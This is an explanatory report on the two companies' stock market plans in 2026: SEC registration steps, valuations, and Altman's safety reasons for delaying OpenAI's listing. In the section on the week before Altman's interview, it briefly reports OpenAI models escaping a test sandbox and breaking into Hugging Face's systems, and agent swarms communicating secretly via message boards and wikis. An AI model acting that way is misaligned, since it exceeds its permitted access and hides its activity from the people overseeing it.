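# Why Anthropic listed and OpenAI waited: the two companies' stock market plans in September 2026

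## The two companies, the US listing process and the calendar of 2026

On 12 September 2026 *Fortune* published remarks by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who called it "an ill-advised moment to go public" and ruled out a stock market listing that year. The same day Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower improvement of AI models. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reported both the remarks and the essay. Anthropic still went ahead with an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares to the general public, and its shares began trading on 19 November.

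### OpenAI and Anthropic

Both companies are based in San Francisco and are frontier developers, meaning that they build the most capable AI models. OpenAI, the older of the two, began in 2015 as a non-profit that meant to develop AI for the common good, and it became widely known for its chatbot, ChatGPT. In 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' interests. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation still oversees the business. According to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), the new structure and a court victory in May 2026 helped clear the way for an IPO. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, had sued to remove Altman and undo the conversion, but the judge dismissed the case after a jury found that Musk had sued too late.

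Former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic in 2021. It makes the Claude models, which many customers use to write software. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too, with the stated purpose of "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. It has no non-profit parent. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is separate from ordinary shareholders, and the trustees should have no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board.

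Before September neither company had a market price, only the valuations private investors had accepted in funding rounds. OpenAI's last valuation was $852 billion, from a $122 billion round in March 2026. Anthropic's was $965 billion, from a $65 billion round announced on 28 May. According to ABC News' *Anthropic races toward a Wall Street debut with a confidential SEC filing* (2026), Anthropic had by then also passed OpenAI in reported revenue, though both companies were still losing money.

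### From confidential draft to first trade

A US company that wants to sell shares to the public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. The usual form is the S-1, a registration statement that contains a prospectus for investors describing the company's business, accounts and risks.

A company can do most of the early work in private through a confidential filing, in which it submits a draft S-1 that the SEC reviews before the public can see it. Congress first allowed this for "emerging growth companies", a category for firms with smaller revenues, and in June 2017 SEC staff extended a similar arrangement to all other companies. Anthropic left the "emerging growth company" box on its S-1 blank, so the staff arrangement applied to it. Under the SEC's *Voluntary Submission of Draft Registration Statements* (2024), a draft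 needs no signature from the company and no consent from its auditors, and the company owes no registration fee until it files publicly. SEC staff do not consider the draft a "filing" in the legal sense, although it is commonly called one.

A team of SEC lawyers and accountants then reviews the draft. They check it against the disclosure rules and read it as an investor would, according to Free Writings' *What's the Deal?* (2022), a guide to the process. The team sends comments, and the company revises the draft. The staff do not judge the company's prospects or whether its shares are a good investment at the offered price. The SEC publishes its correspondence with the company no earlier than 20 business days after it clears the offering, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

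The company then files its S-1 publicly, this time with signatures, signed audit reports and the fee. It must also release the first confidential draft and every amendment to it, so readers can see what changed during the review. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October. Its S-1 left the number of shares and the price range blank, which is normal at that point.

A company must make its S-1 and earlier drafts public at least 15 days before its roadshow, the period in which the company and its banks present the offering to investors before setting the price. The SEC staff set this condition in *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded*, the announcement that opened confidential review to larger companies. If there is no roadshow, the 15 days are counted back from the date the company wants its registration to take effect. The company must agree to this in a cover letter when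 it submits its draft. The law firm WSGR told its clients that the SEC widened other parts of the policy in 2025 but kept the 15 days for IPOs. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and, as Anthropic (2026) announced, launched its roadshow on 10 November, after the minimum 15 days.

The roadshow also includes a price range, which for Anthropic was $70 to $78 a share. The underwriters, the banks that run the sale, collect indications of how many shares investors would buy and at what price. When they have enough, the company asks the SEC to declare the registration statement "effective", usually after the market closes on the day of pricing. No one may sell the shares until then. Anthropic set a final price of $83 on 18 November, and the SEC declared its registration statement effective the same day (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began the next morning on Nasdaq, one of the two main US stock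 exchanges, and the sale closed on 20 November.

Anthropic took 147 days to go from its confidential draft to its public S-1, and another 24 days to reach its first trade. Outsiders therefore had less than a month to study the company's accounts before they could buy its shares on the exchange. In September, when commentators were comparing the two companies' plans, neither company had published a prospectus.

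### Why a confidential filing commits a company to nothing

Both companies were in the confidential stage by early June. Anthropic was the first to announce this, saying on 1 June that it had submitted a draft that day. It wrote that the step "gives us the option to go public after the SEC completes its review", depending on market conditions and other factors. Patrick Corrigan, a law professor at Notre Dame University who studies IPOs, told the Associated Press that "we were all expecting OpenAI to go first".

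In the autumn of 2025, Altman called an IPO the "most likely path" for OpenAI, citing its size and need for capital. In April 2026, Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, declined to give a timetable but said the company already measured its revenue the way a listed company would have to report it.

OpenAI announced its draft filing on 8 June, a week after Anthropic announced its own. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," the company wrote in *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026). It said only that it had "recently submitted" the draft, so the submission date is unknown and may have come before Anthropic's. Like Anthropic, OpenAI described the draft as an option. It had not settled the timing and said a listing "may be a while", because some of what it wanted to do was probably easier as a private company.

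The word is accurate in both cases. A company that submits a draft has spent money on lawyers and auditors, but it has paid no filing fee, sold no shares and promised no date. It can abandon the draft, and its competitors will normally never see the accounts inside. The SEC staff warn, however, that a public statement about an offering may affect whether the agency can withhold the draft from a request under the Freedom of Information Act. Withdrawing after a public filing is more damaging, because everyone can then see the accounts, but even a public S-1 does not oblige a company to sell shares. The company commits itself at pricing, when it signs its agreement with the underwriters.

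As far as the public record showed, the two companies were at the same formal step on 12 September. Each had disclosed a confidential draft, and neither had publicly filed an S-1. They differed in what they intended to do next, and only OpenAI's chief executive had ruled out listing in 2026.

### What a company may say while in registration

US law makes the two companies' motives harder to compare because it restricts what a company may say about itself before an IPO. Under Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer its shares before it files a registration statement. It may not make written offers until that statement includes a prospectus with a price range, and it may not complete sales until the SEC declares the statement effective. Submitting a confidential draft does not allow a company to start offering shares, because SEC staff do not count the draft as a filing.

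The restriction covers more than explicit offers. The SEC may treat statements about the growth of a company, or of its whole industry, as an attempt to build investor interest before the offering, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's guide *Communications during the IPO Process* (2025). Lawyers call an early offer "gun-jumping" and the period of restraint the "quiet period". Federal law does not define "quiet period", but the SEC's explainer *Quiet Period* says it lasts at least from the filing of a registration statement until the SEC declares it effective. Practitioners use an earlier starting point. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, says the restrictions begin when a company decides to proceed with an IPO, and advises board members and large investors to observe them as well as managers.

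A company planning an offering can still communicate in some ways. Rule 135 under the Securities Act permits a short notice of the planned offering. Both companies cited that rule in June, which is partly why Anthropic's notice contains so little detail. Companies may also keep publishing ordinary factual information about their business. Since 2019, Rule 163B has let companies of any size privately gauge interest from large institutional investors, so those investors may have heard from a company that has said nothing in public. The restrictions as a whole may loosen. SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in May 2026 that he would welcome reform of communication rules that had not been updated in more than 20 years, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026).

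In practice, these limits restricted Anthropic more than OpenAI. Amodei could write about the pace of AI development, but he had a legal reason not to explain in public why Anthropic's shares should go on sale that autumn. Altman was explaining why there would be no sale, which is hard to mistake for an offer, even from a company that had submitted a draft to the SEC. Any reticence from Anthropic in September is therefore weak evidence about its motives, and Altman may have been more open partly because he risked less by talking.

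### The calendar

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, also affected the timing. It had merged with his AI business, xAI, in February 2026 and was pitching itself to investors as an AI company. It was on its roadshow when OpenAI disclosed its draft, and it listed later in June. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that SpaceX raised $75 billion, while Ma gives $85 billion. The higher figure probably includes proceeds from the extra shares that underwriters usually have the right to buy.

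| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 June | Anthropic discloses its confidential filing |
| 8 June | OpenAI discloses its confidential filing |
| June, after the 8th | SpaceX completes its IPO |
| 25 June | *The New York Times* reports that OpenAI is leaning towards moving its IPO from 2026 to 2027 |
| 26 June | Further reports of an OpenAI delay appear |
| 19 August | OpenAI's finance chief comments on the company's listing plans |
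| 11 September | Altman gives his interview to *Fortune* |
| 12 September | *Fortune* publishes Altman's remarks; Amodei publishes his essay |
| 26 October | Anthropic files its S-1 publicly |
| 10 November | Anthropic launches its roadshow |
| 18 November | Anthropic prices its IPO |
| 19 November | Anthropic's shares begin trading on Nasdaq |

*The New York Times* reported the idea of a 2027 listing eleven weeks before Altman's September interview. At that time, according to Ma, a leading consideration was how SpaceX's shares had performed since their debut. OpenAI had already indicated in its notice of 8 June that there might be a wait. In the interview, Altman himself said "not 2026" and gave the work that safety would require as the reason.

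Altman did not promise a 2027 listing either. When *Fortune*'s editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, pressed him on whether he had ruled out 2026 in favour of the following year, he answered, "I would say not 2026," and went on to talk about safety, alignment (the work of making AI systems act as people intend) and cooperation between the industry and governments. He said OpenAI would list when the business was ready and when the company was ready for "what the moment is like in society with this technology", but he gave no date for meeting either condition.

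## OpenAI's stated reason: safety work that shareholders might not want

In an interview on Friday 11 September, Altman told Shontell that the timing was wrong "given everything happening with safety", and added that "we don't feel pressure on that". *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) called this the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026.

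Altman made three claims without separating them: that safety and alignment work has to come first, that society has to adjust to more capable models one level at a time, and that OpenAI has to stay free to make decisions that hurt its own business. A listing could make all three harder, but to very different degrees.

### The week before the interview

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment during an evaluation and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Altman described the episode as OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Ma also mentions swarms of AI agents that secretly communicated through online message boards and disused wiki pages.

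Meanwhile, the models were improving quickly. When GPT-6 Astra was released in early September, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said, "Welcome to the AGI era." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. By 8 September, an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Altman said he had not expected that so soon.

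On the same day, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and he accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives".

AI researchers had discussed the probability of such a catastrophe for years. Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*, put Musk's estimate at 10% to 20% and Amodei's at 10% to 25%. The public alarm was new, and she compared it to February 2020, when people began to take COVID seriously. The alarm explains why Altman was talking about safety that Friday, but because Coxon had accused both companies, it does not explain why Anthropic listed and OpenAI waited.

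Altman had also started talking about slowing down before Coxon resigned. In Sources' *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, an interview from the start of September, he explained why OpenAI had slowed parts of its frontier research and delayed a major run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. He said safety mattered more than "any company's momentum". On 3 September he predicted that progress on alignment and safety would set OpenAI's pace from then on, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). In the week of the resignation he told employees that the company was considering slowing its most advanced work, according to a Bloomberg report that Ma cites. So he did not invent the safety argument in response to Coxon, although these earlier remarks, as reported, do not connect it to the IPO.

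Altman also hinted at an agreement among AI companies. "I'm not going to pre-announce private discussions," he told Shontell, but he added that he thought it would happen. *Fortune*'s writers disagreed about what "it" was. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, expected the heads of the leading companies to meet at some point to discuss safety. Shontell wrote that Altman had alluded to a pact to slow down while safety work caught up, and Ma wrote that the companies might be close to announcing one. The quotes support a meeting more clearly than a pact, though Shontell was in the room and may have had more evidence. Amodei's essay the next day also called for slower progress, which made some kind of coordination look more plausible.

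### Safety and alignment work first

Altman said he was "happy to be able to do that as a private company", referring to the safety work ahead (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). He also proposed a rule that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model unless it can make a credible safety case, meaning an argument, backed by evidence, that people can control and monitor the model and that it acts as they intend. Fortune reports that OpenAI had already paused training runs to strengthen its safeguards, including a two-week pause it disclosed in August.

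A pause is expensive because researchers still draw their salaries and payments still fall due under compute commitments, the contracts by which AI companies pay for computing capacity in future years. Existing models keep bringing in revenue, so most of the damage comes later, when a new model arrives late and some customers have moved to a rival. A private company can absorb much of this out of public view, because investors usually revalue it only when it raises money or arranges a sale of existing shares. Listed US companies have long reported results every quarter, and analysts compare each set with their forecasts, so the share price can fall within minutes if the results disappoint.

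If a company's shares fall by 20%, it must issue 25% more of them to raise the same sum. The shares it has given its researchers are also worth less, which makes the researchers harder to keep. The company can still pause, but doing so becomes more expensive just when managers are deciding whether their doubts about a model are serious enough to act on.

An IPO would also have taken months of executives' time. Altman did not say this directly, but it fits his remark that "we got a lot of stuff to do".

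The pauses over the summer are decent evidence that OpenAI would stop training for safety reasons, but poor evidence that it had to be private to do so. Shareholders in a listed AI company might well tolerate a two-week pause. The argument for staying private is stronger for a long pause with no end date, because a safety case depends on research results and no chief executive can promise investors when those will come.

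### Society "at each level of capability"

Altman told Shontell that "society needs to contend with these models at each level of capability". On this view, OpenAI should expect to stop at intervals rather than build the strongest model it can and release it when finished. Ma reports that the company had discussed pausing when its models reached new levels, so that safety and alignment could advance. Altman wanted other developers, and ideally foreign governments, to take part. He called for common standards for developing and testing models, and wanted the United States and China to cooperate on safety rules while they compete.

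This makes OpenAI's release schedule depend partly on people outside OpenAI, which is awkward for a listed company. US law does not require such a company to announce every important fact immediately, but its regular reports must discuss known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to affect its results. A decision to hold back a major model could easily qualify. An SEC rule called Regulation FD also bars a listed company from giving selected investors important news before everyone else, unless they agree to keep it confidential. A private company can call its largest backers, explain that a model worries its researchers and ask for patience, but a listed company would have to handle that conversation much more carefully.

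A listing would also make Altman's public warnings riskier. In the Axios interview, he said of the latest models that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". If OpenAI were listed, a remark like that could move the share price and lawyers would want to review it first, so he might speak less candidly.

Yet disclosure duties also help outsiders. Altman argued in the interview that AI companies should report and investigate serious accidents more openly. A listed OpenAI would have to publish audited accounts and describe its main risks, and could face lawsuits if these misled investors. Securities law bases disclosure on what matters to investors, so OpenAI would not have to publish everything a safety researcher wants to know. Still, if society needs to contend with these models, more compulsory disclosure from the company that builds them should help, so this claim supports staying private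 the least of Altman's three.

A better version of the argument is that an IPO on this scale would leave many ordinary savers holding OpenAI stock, often through funds, and they would lose money whenever the company or a government slowed development. That could make slowing down politically harder. Altman did not argue this in the published remarks, but it would connect the timing of a listing to society's ability to respond.

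### Decisions that hurt the business

Altman's most direct argument was that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders" to fulfil its mission. He gave this as the reason the company had "put up with this incredibly complicated structure for a long time". In that structure, the non-profit Foundation controls the board through a special class of shares. It would keep that control even if it sold its 26% stake, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

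Lawsuits are the clearest way a listing could narrow that freedom. When a share price drops sharply, US investors often sue as a group. They argue that the company misled them beforehand, for example by describing a model as on schedule when managers already doubted its safety. They rarely need to argue that the decision behind the fall was wrong. Courts can presume that investors in an efficient public market relied on such statements, because the market price reflects them, and this makes a class action much easier to bring. Investors in a private company can also sue for fraud, but they generally have to show that they relied on what the company told them.

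A company faces an extra legal risk in the months after an IPO, because Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue over a material error or omission in the registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. If OpenAI had listed in October and shelved its most valuable model in December, buyers would have searched the prospectus for any sign that the company had expected to do so. The strongest reading of "right now" is probably that a company expecting to make sudden and costly safety decisions would struggle to describe its next year to investors. That difficulty does not rule out a listing, since a prospectus can warn of the risk, and Anthropic had to write its own prospectus the same autumn.

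OpenAI already has shareholders. Investors have put more than $180 billion into it, according to Garfinkle, and they expect a return. Altman told Shontell that he would have no problem standing up to them if he needed to pause or stop AI development. In October he went further, telling *Vanity Fair* that if the mission hurt OpenAI's share price, "then it falls" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*).

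These assurances weaken the case for waiting. If Altman would defy his investors and ignore the share price, public shareholders should not worry him much. His best reply is that a company's restraint should not depend on one person's willingness to resist investors. Directors, employees and lenders all react to a falling share price, and a later chief executive might care about it more. Private backers are also few enough for him to persuade in person, and they cannot easily sell at short notice. That is a fair reply, but it shows only that private ownership reduces the pressure from investors.

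### How old the argument is

Altman raised this concern in June 2023, long before OpenAI had a draft S-1 or a weak market to worry about, so it looks less like an excuse invented in September 2026. At an event in Abu Dhabi that month, he said that in developing superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, OpenAI would probably make "some decisions that public market investors would view very strangely". *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t go public now* (Shin, 2023) reported this as his reason for not listing soon. The remark is close to what he told Shontell about shareholders.

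Altman's later remarks show that he was already reluctant to list in 2025, but they are more about convenience and temperament than safety. *Sam Altman sometimes wishes OpenAI were public* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that in November 2025 he had no date in mind for an IPO and the board had made no decision, though he assumed that OpenAI would list someday. *Sam Altman says he’s ‘0%’ excited to be CEO* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported that a month later he told a podcast he was "0%" excited about running a public company and that being one might be "really annoying". The podcast's host, Kantrowitz, quoted him as saying "It's wonderful to be a private company" and concluded that OpenAI would not list in 2026, nine months before Altman confirmed it.

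OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, sounded keener on going public. In April 2026 she said, "I want us to be ready," and noted that public markets were much bigger than private ones, according to Fortune (2026). She also thought being public would help the company's standing.

OpenAI's notice of 8 June supports Altman's claim that the company was in no hurry to list, but leaves open whether safety was the reason. OpenAI wrote that a listing might have to wait because of "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", and called the choice "a complicated set of tradeoffs". It published this three months before Altman's interview, so the idea that private ownership had practical advantages was already company policy. The notice doesn't mention safety, alignment or pauses. The "things" could have been safety work, but they could equally have been large investments that would lose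 money for years, or a reorganisation that managers preferred to carry out in private.

### What Altman left open

Altman named no safety condition for a listing. His demand for a credible safety case applied to training and deploying models, not to selling shares. He did not say whether an agreement among the AI companies, a new law, or a certain period without another escape like the one in July would be enough. He also did not describe a test of whether OpenAI was ready for "what the moment is like in society", or say who would apply it.

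Some of the coverage gave a date for the IPO, though Altman had not. Shontell wrote that it would not take place until 2027, and Garfinkle's article had the same year in its headline. Estrada was more careful and wrote "2027 or later".

These gaps matter because Altman's reasoning has no obvious stopping point. If society must contend with the models at each level of capability, each new level brings another reason to pause and to avoid shareholders who might object. More capable models in 2027 would strengthen the case for staying private, unless safety work had caught up by then. Altman did not say how investors, or anyone else outside OpenAI, could tell whether it had.

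## The commercial explanation: price, rivals and a date set months earlier

Eleven weeks before Altman told *Fortune* that safety made this the wrong time for an IPO, newspapers reported that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 because of the price. Their explanation, which did not involve safety, was that Altman wanted public investors to value the company at $1 trillion and his advisers doubted that investors would do so in 2026. OpenAI had also raised enough private money to wait.

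### An argument inside OpenAI

The trillion-dollar figure dates from October 2025, when Reuters reported that OpenAI was preparing an IPO that could value it at up to about $1 trillion. NDTV carried the report as *OpenAI Setting Stage For IPO That Can Give $1 Trillion Valuation*. It cited three people familiar with the matter and said the company had discussed raising at least $60 billion. Fortune (2025), drawing on the same Reuters report, noted that Friar, the finance chief, was already looking at a 2027 listing.

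Altman apparently wanted to move faster. In January 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was preparing to list in the fourth quarter. Executives worried that Anthropic might list first, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI planning IPO for late 2026, fears Anthropic might go public first*. In May, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Preparing to File for an IPO in the Coming Weeks* still gave autumn as the target, citing one unnamed person.

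Friar preferred 2027 for financial reasons. She had warned colleagues that about $600 billion of future spending on data centres and computing could strain the company if revenue did not grow faster, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?*. Friar also thought the burden of public reporting called for more time, according to *OpenAI: Waiting for $1 Trillion* (Rolfes, 2026), a July note for the market research firm PitchBook. Meanwhile, Altman had banks and lawyers working towards a debut as early as September. In an April note, Rolfes had already given mid-to-late 2027 as the realistic window for a listing.

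These accounts of the disagreement rely largely on unnamed sources. But Reuters reported Friar's preference for 2027 almost a year before Coxon resigned, so nobody can have invented the date to suit the safety debate of September 2026.

### The June reports

On 25 June Rob Copeland and Mike Isaac of *The New York Times*, citing three unnamed people, reported that OpenAI was leaning towards waiting. According to Quartz (2026), which summarised the article, advisers had told Altman he could either wait until 2027 and list at $1 trillion or list sooner at a lower valuation. Altman reportedly called any cut to the target a nonstarter. The advisers were worried about volatile technology shares and about SpaceX, whose shares had fallen sharply after an early rise. The Decoder also mentions OpenAI's heavy losses and stalled growth in ChatGPT's user numbers.

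*OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) relayed two more reports from 26 June. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was considering a listing as late as 2027, which could mean listing after Anthropic. CNBC reported that OpenAI had not yet set a date or held meetings with investors. Shares in SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest backers, fell by up to 13% that day.

The most important evidence for the commercial explanation is Altman's reported refusal to go below $1 trillion, which the *Times* attributed to unnamed sources. The Bloomberg report supports the date but does not confirm what Altman told his advisers. On the record, OpenAI had said only that it had not decided on timing.

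Reports also differ on how far OpenAI was from the $1 trillion target. Quartz compares the target with a valuation of $730 billion, a gap of $270 billion, but that valuation excludes the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March. Including the new money, investors valued the company at $852 billion, which reduces the gap to $148 billion. Altman was therefore asking public investors to pay about 17% more than private investors had paid three months earlier.

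### The lesson from SpaceX

SpaceX sold its shares at $135 each in June. Within three trading days the price reached $225.64, according to Rolfes, but by 23 June it had fallen as low as $147.11. It closed near $153 on 25 June, the day of the *Times* report.

SpaceX had raised its money, and anyone who bought at the offer price was still about 13% ahead. But people who bought on the exchange near the top had lost money, some of them almost a third. OpenAI's advisers had reason to care about these losses, because a very large IPO depends on ordinary investors as well as big funds, and people who have just lost money on one expensive AI stock may not want another. Employees and early backers also usually have to keep their shares for some months after an IPO, so they benefit little from a price that jumps for three days and then falls.

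Investors also had to supply a great deal of money. By Rolfes' count, all US IPOs in 2025 together raised roughly $45 billion. SpaceX had just raised far more than that in one sale, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to seek tens of billions more.

Still, two weeks of trading in SpaceX, a company best known for rockets, is weak evidence of what investors would pay for OpenAI. Rolfes points out that AI companies have no special skill at timing the stock market, and a company that waits for better conditions may get worse ones. Anthropic saw the same fall in SpaceX's shares and carried on with its plans. The fall can therefore explain why only OpenAI waited only if OpenAI had more to fear from a cautious market, either because its target was harder to reach or because its accounts would look worse.

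### What a higher price would save

When a company sells new shares, the buyers' stake equals the money they put in divided by the company's value after the sale. Suppose OpenAI raised $60 billion, the low end of the range Reuters reported. If investors valued the company at $852 billion before the sale, it would be worth $912 billion afterwards, and the new shareholders would own 60/912, or 6.6%. If they valued it at $1 trillion before the sale, the new shareholders would own 60/1,060, or 5.7%.

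At the higher price, the existing owners would keep an extra 0.9 percentage points of the company, worth almost $10 billion. That is a modest reward for delaying a $60 billion sale, and OpenAI would lose much of it if it ran short of cash while waiting and had to sell shares privately at the old price. Waiting is worthwhile if the company can manage without the money or find private investors who will pay more.

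The price mattered for other reasons too. Each existing share, including those OpenAI gives its staff, would be worth about 17% more at a $1 trillion valuation than at the March valuation of $852 billion. A listing at or below the March figure would have left that round's investors with no gain or a loss. OpenAI also expected to need more capital after the IPO, and a weak first price could make later share sales more expensive.

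Rolfes infers from the delay that OpenAI's management did not expect investors to value the company at $1 trillion. If they had, he argues, they would have gone ahead. That is reasonable if the *Times* described the choice correctly. But he also infers that investors would have valued it at no more than $852 billion, which does not follow. Investors who rejected a $1 trillion valuation might have accepted $900 billion, and Altman would reportedly have turned that down as well.

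### Friar's staff meeting

On 19 August Friar told an all-hands meeting that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", if not sooner. She said it could still list in 2026 if "our business continues to inflect", presumably meaning that growth kept speeding up. PYMNTS's *OpenAI CFO Tells Employees Public Debut Coming by 2027* (2026) and Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026) both took these remarks from CNBC. Dina notes that CNBC's sources were two unnamed people familiar with the comments.

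Friar called the IPO "a milestone, another fundraise" and said the $122 billion from March gave OpenAI flexibility over timing. This is close to the simplest form of the commercial explanation, in which a company that has just raised a huge sum can choose when to raise more, and will do so sooner if strong growth improves the price. Friar also told staff that OpenAI's run rate (a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year) had risen 35% so far that quarter. The published accounts of the meeting do not mention safety as a reason to wait, but they include only a few sentences of what she said.

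Investors wanted a clearer view of OpenAI's finances before a listing, CNBC reported, and some were worried about a run of executive departures. They had also seen competition grow and SpaceX's shares trade unevenly. Anthropic had just overtaken OpenAI in quarterly revenue. Friar told employees not to worry if Anthropic listed first, because "we are running our own race". A finance chief would say this to calm staff whether or not it was true, and in January OpenAI's executives had reportedly been worried about Anthropic listing first.

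### Listing beside Anthropic or after it

Rolfes suggests that OpenAI might have preferred not to list in the same season as Anthropic because investors could have compared the two companies' prospectuses in detail. A prospectus in autumn 2026 would have shown OpenAI's large losses for 2025 just as Anthropic was expected to report its first quarterly operating profit. The main figures in a 2027 prospectus would be for 2026, which OpenAI expected to look better.

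In an autumn prospectus, OpenAI would also have had to describe its compute commitments precisely. Its public figure for infrastructure was about $1.4 trillion in late 2025, but by February 2026 it was citing about $600 billion of compute spending through 2030. Private investors had accepted less detail, but the SEC and short sellers would have examined every contract it disclosed.

Letting Anthropic go first was risky for OpenAI, because Anthropic's share price would become the obvious standard for valuing OpenAI. In July, private investors were valuing OpenAI at about 34 times its run rate and Anthropic at about 20 times. Rolfes calculates that OpenAI needed a run rate of about $29 billion to justify a $1 trillion valuation at its own multiple, and about $49 billion at Anthropic's, nearly double the $25 billion it then had. The two companies count revenue differently, so the multiples exaggerate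 the gap. Still, if Anthropic's shares did badly, OpenAI might find $1 trillion harder to reach in 2027 than in 2026.

So waiting was risky even in purely commercial terms. It made sense if OpenAI's managers expected growth to more than offset any fall in the multiple, and Friar's August figures gave them some reason to.

### A better offer in September

The price explanation became harder to support within days of Altman's interview. On 15 September the *Financial Times* reported that large investors had started early talks with OpenAI about a private funding round at about $1.2 trillion. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) summarised a *New York Times* report that OpenAI thought it was worth at least $1.5 trillion. Both newspapers relied on unnamed people, and no one had agreed to anything.

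If they were right, some investors were offering more than Altman had reportedly demanded in June. A shortage of buyers at $1 trillion therefore cannot fully explain why in September OpenAI ruled out listing in 2026. Public investors might have refused a price that a few large funds would pay, or OpenAI might have raised its target as the business grew.

Private money on such terms also gave OpenAI a new commercial reason to wait, because the company could raise a large sum at a high price without publishing its accounts. One person told Bloomberg that the extra funds could let OpenAI delay its listing by another quarter or two. Altman's remark that "we don't feel pressure on that" is easy to understand if he knew of the investors' interest when he spoke, but the public reports do not establish whether he did.

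The offer was less certain than it had seemed. By 1 December OpenAI had cut the amount it sought from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had not yet completed the smaller round. The lower valuation target was still well above June's figure of $1 trillion.

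### One date, several explanations

The day after Altman's remarks appeared, Stan (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, an article for The Next Web, that the date had already been 2027 for months. She counted at least three successive explanations for it: "Valuation, readiness, and now safety." She added that this did not make the safety explanation untrue.

The article wrongly places Friar's staff meeting before the June reports about price. The meeting took place eight weeks after them. The label "readiness" also only loosely describes what Friar reportedly said, which was mostly about growth and having enough cash.

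Altman had given staff a reason to delay before the newspapers reported anything about a $1 trillion minimum. In the week of the June filing, he told them to expect an IPO "within the next year" and said that rapid progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could make a delay advantageous. The Standard's *OpenAI expects to go public within the next year* relayed this from The Information, a technology news site. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* quotes his reasoning that the technology could transform the world unpredictably, and that OpenAI might have "good reasons to be a private company" while that happened. This reasoning was not quite about safety, but it resembles what he told *Fortune* in September.

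The explanations also came from different people. Unnamed sources talked about valuation, Friar about growth, and Altman about the technology and safety. In November OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, talked about readiness again, telling a conference that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Executives with different jobs can give different reasons for the same decision without any of them lying. Stan's observation does establish that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027 before the events of early September, so those events cannot be the original cause of the delay.

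However, she goes too far in saying that the delay was not news. On 19 August, Friar had left open a 2026 listing. If OpenAI had moved at Anthropic's pace after its June announcement, it would have listed in late November. Altman ruled that out in September, citing safety.

At *Fortune*, Garfinkle accepted that the fears about safety were valid but wondered whether "apocalyptic fears of the future" might be easier to discuss than present problems. She noted that investors had put a lot of money into OpenAI and that their chance to cash out now seemed distant. She offered no evidence that Altman was using safety to avoid the subject, and her article's headline said that markets "aren't the culprit". But OpenAI did have present problems in September, including losses, departing executives and a rival with higher revenue, and an IPO that autumn would have forced it to discuss them in detail.

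## Anthropic's case for listing while asking the industry to slow down

Anthropic was preparing to list while OpenAI waited. As of 6 September, no public document named the exchange or the banks, or gave the size of the sale, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a guide for investors. In mid-September, Business Insider reported that Anthropic had chosen Nasdaq. The company was also reportedly in talks with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, about an investment of up to $10 billion, and was considering raising as much as $100 billion at a valuation of about $2 trillion. *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization* (Randall, 2026) collected these reports and warned that the talks were preliminary and could change. The price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) later implied a smaller sale, of $58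 billion to $64 billion.

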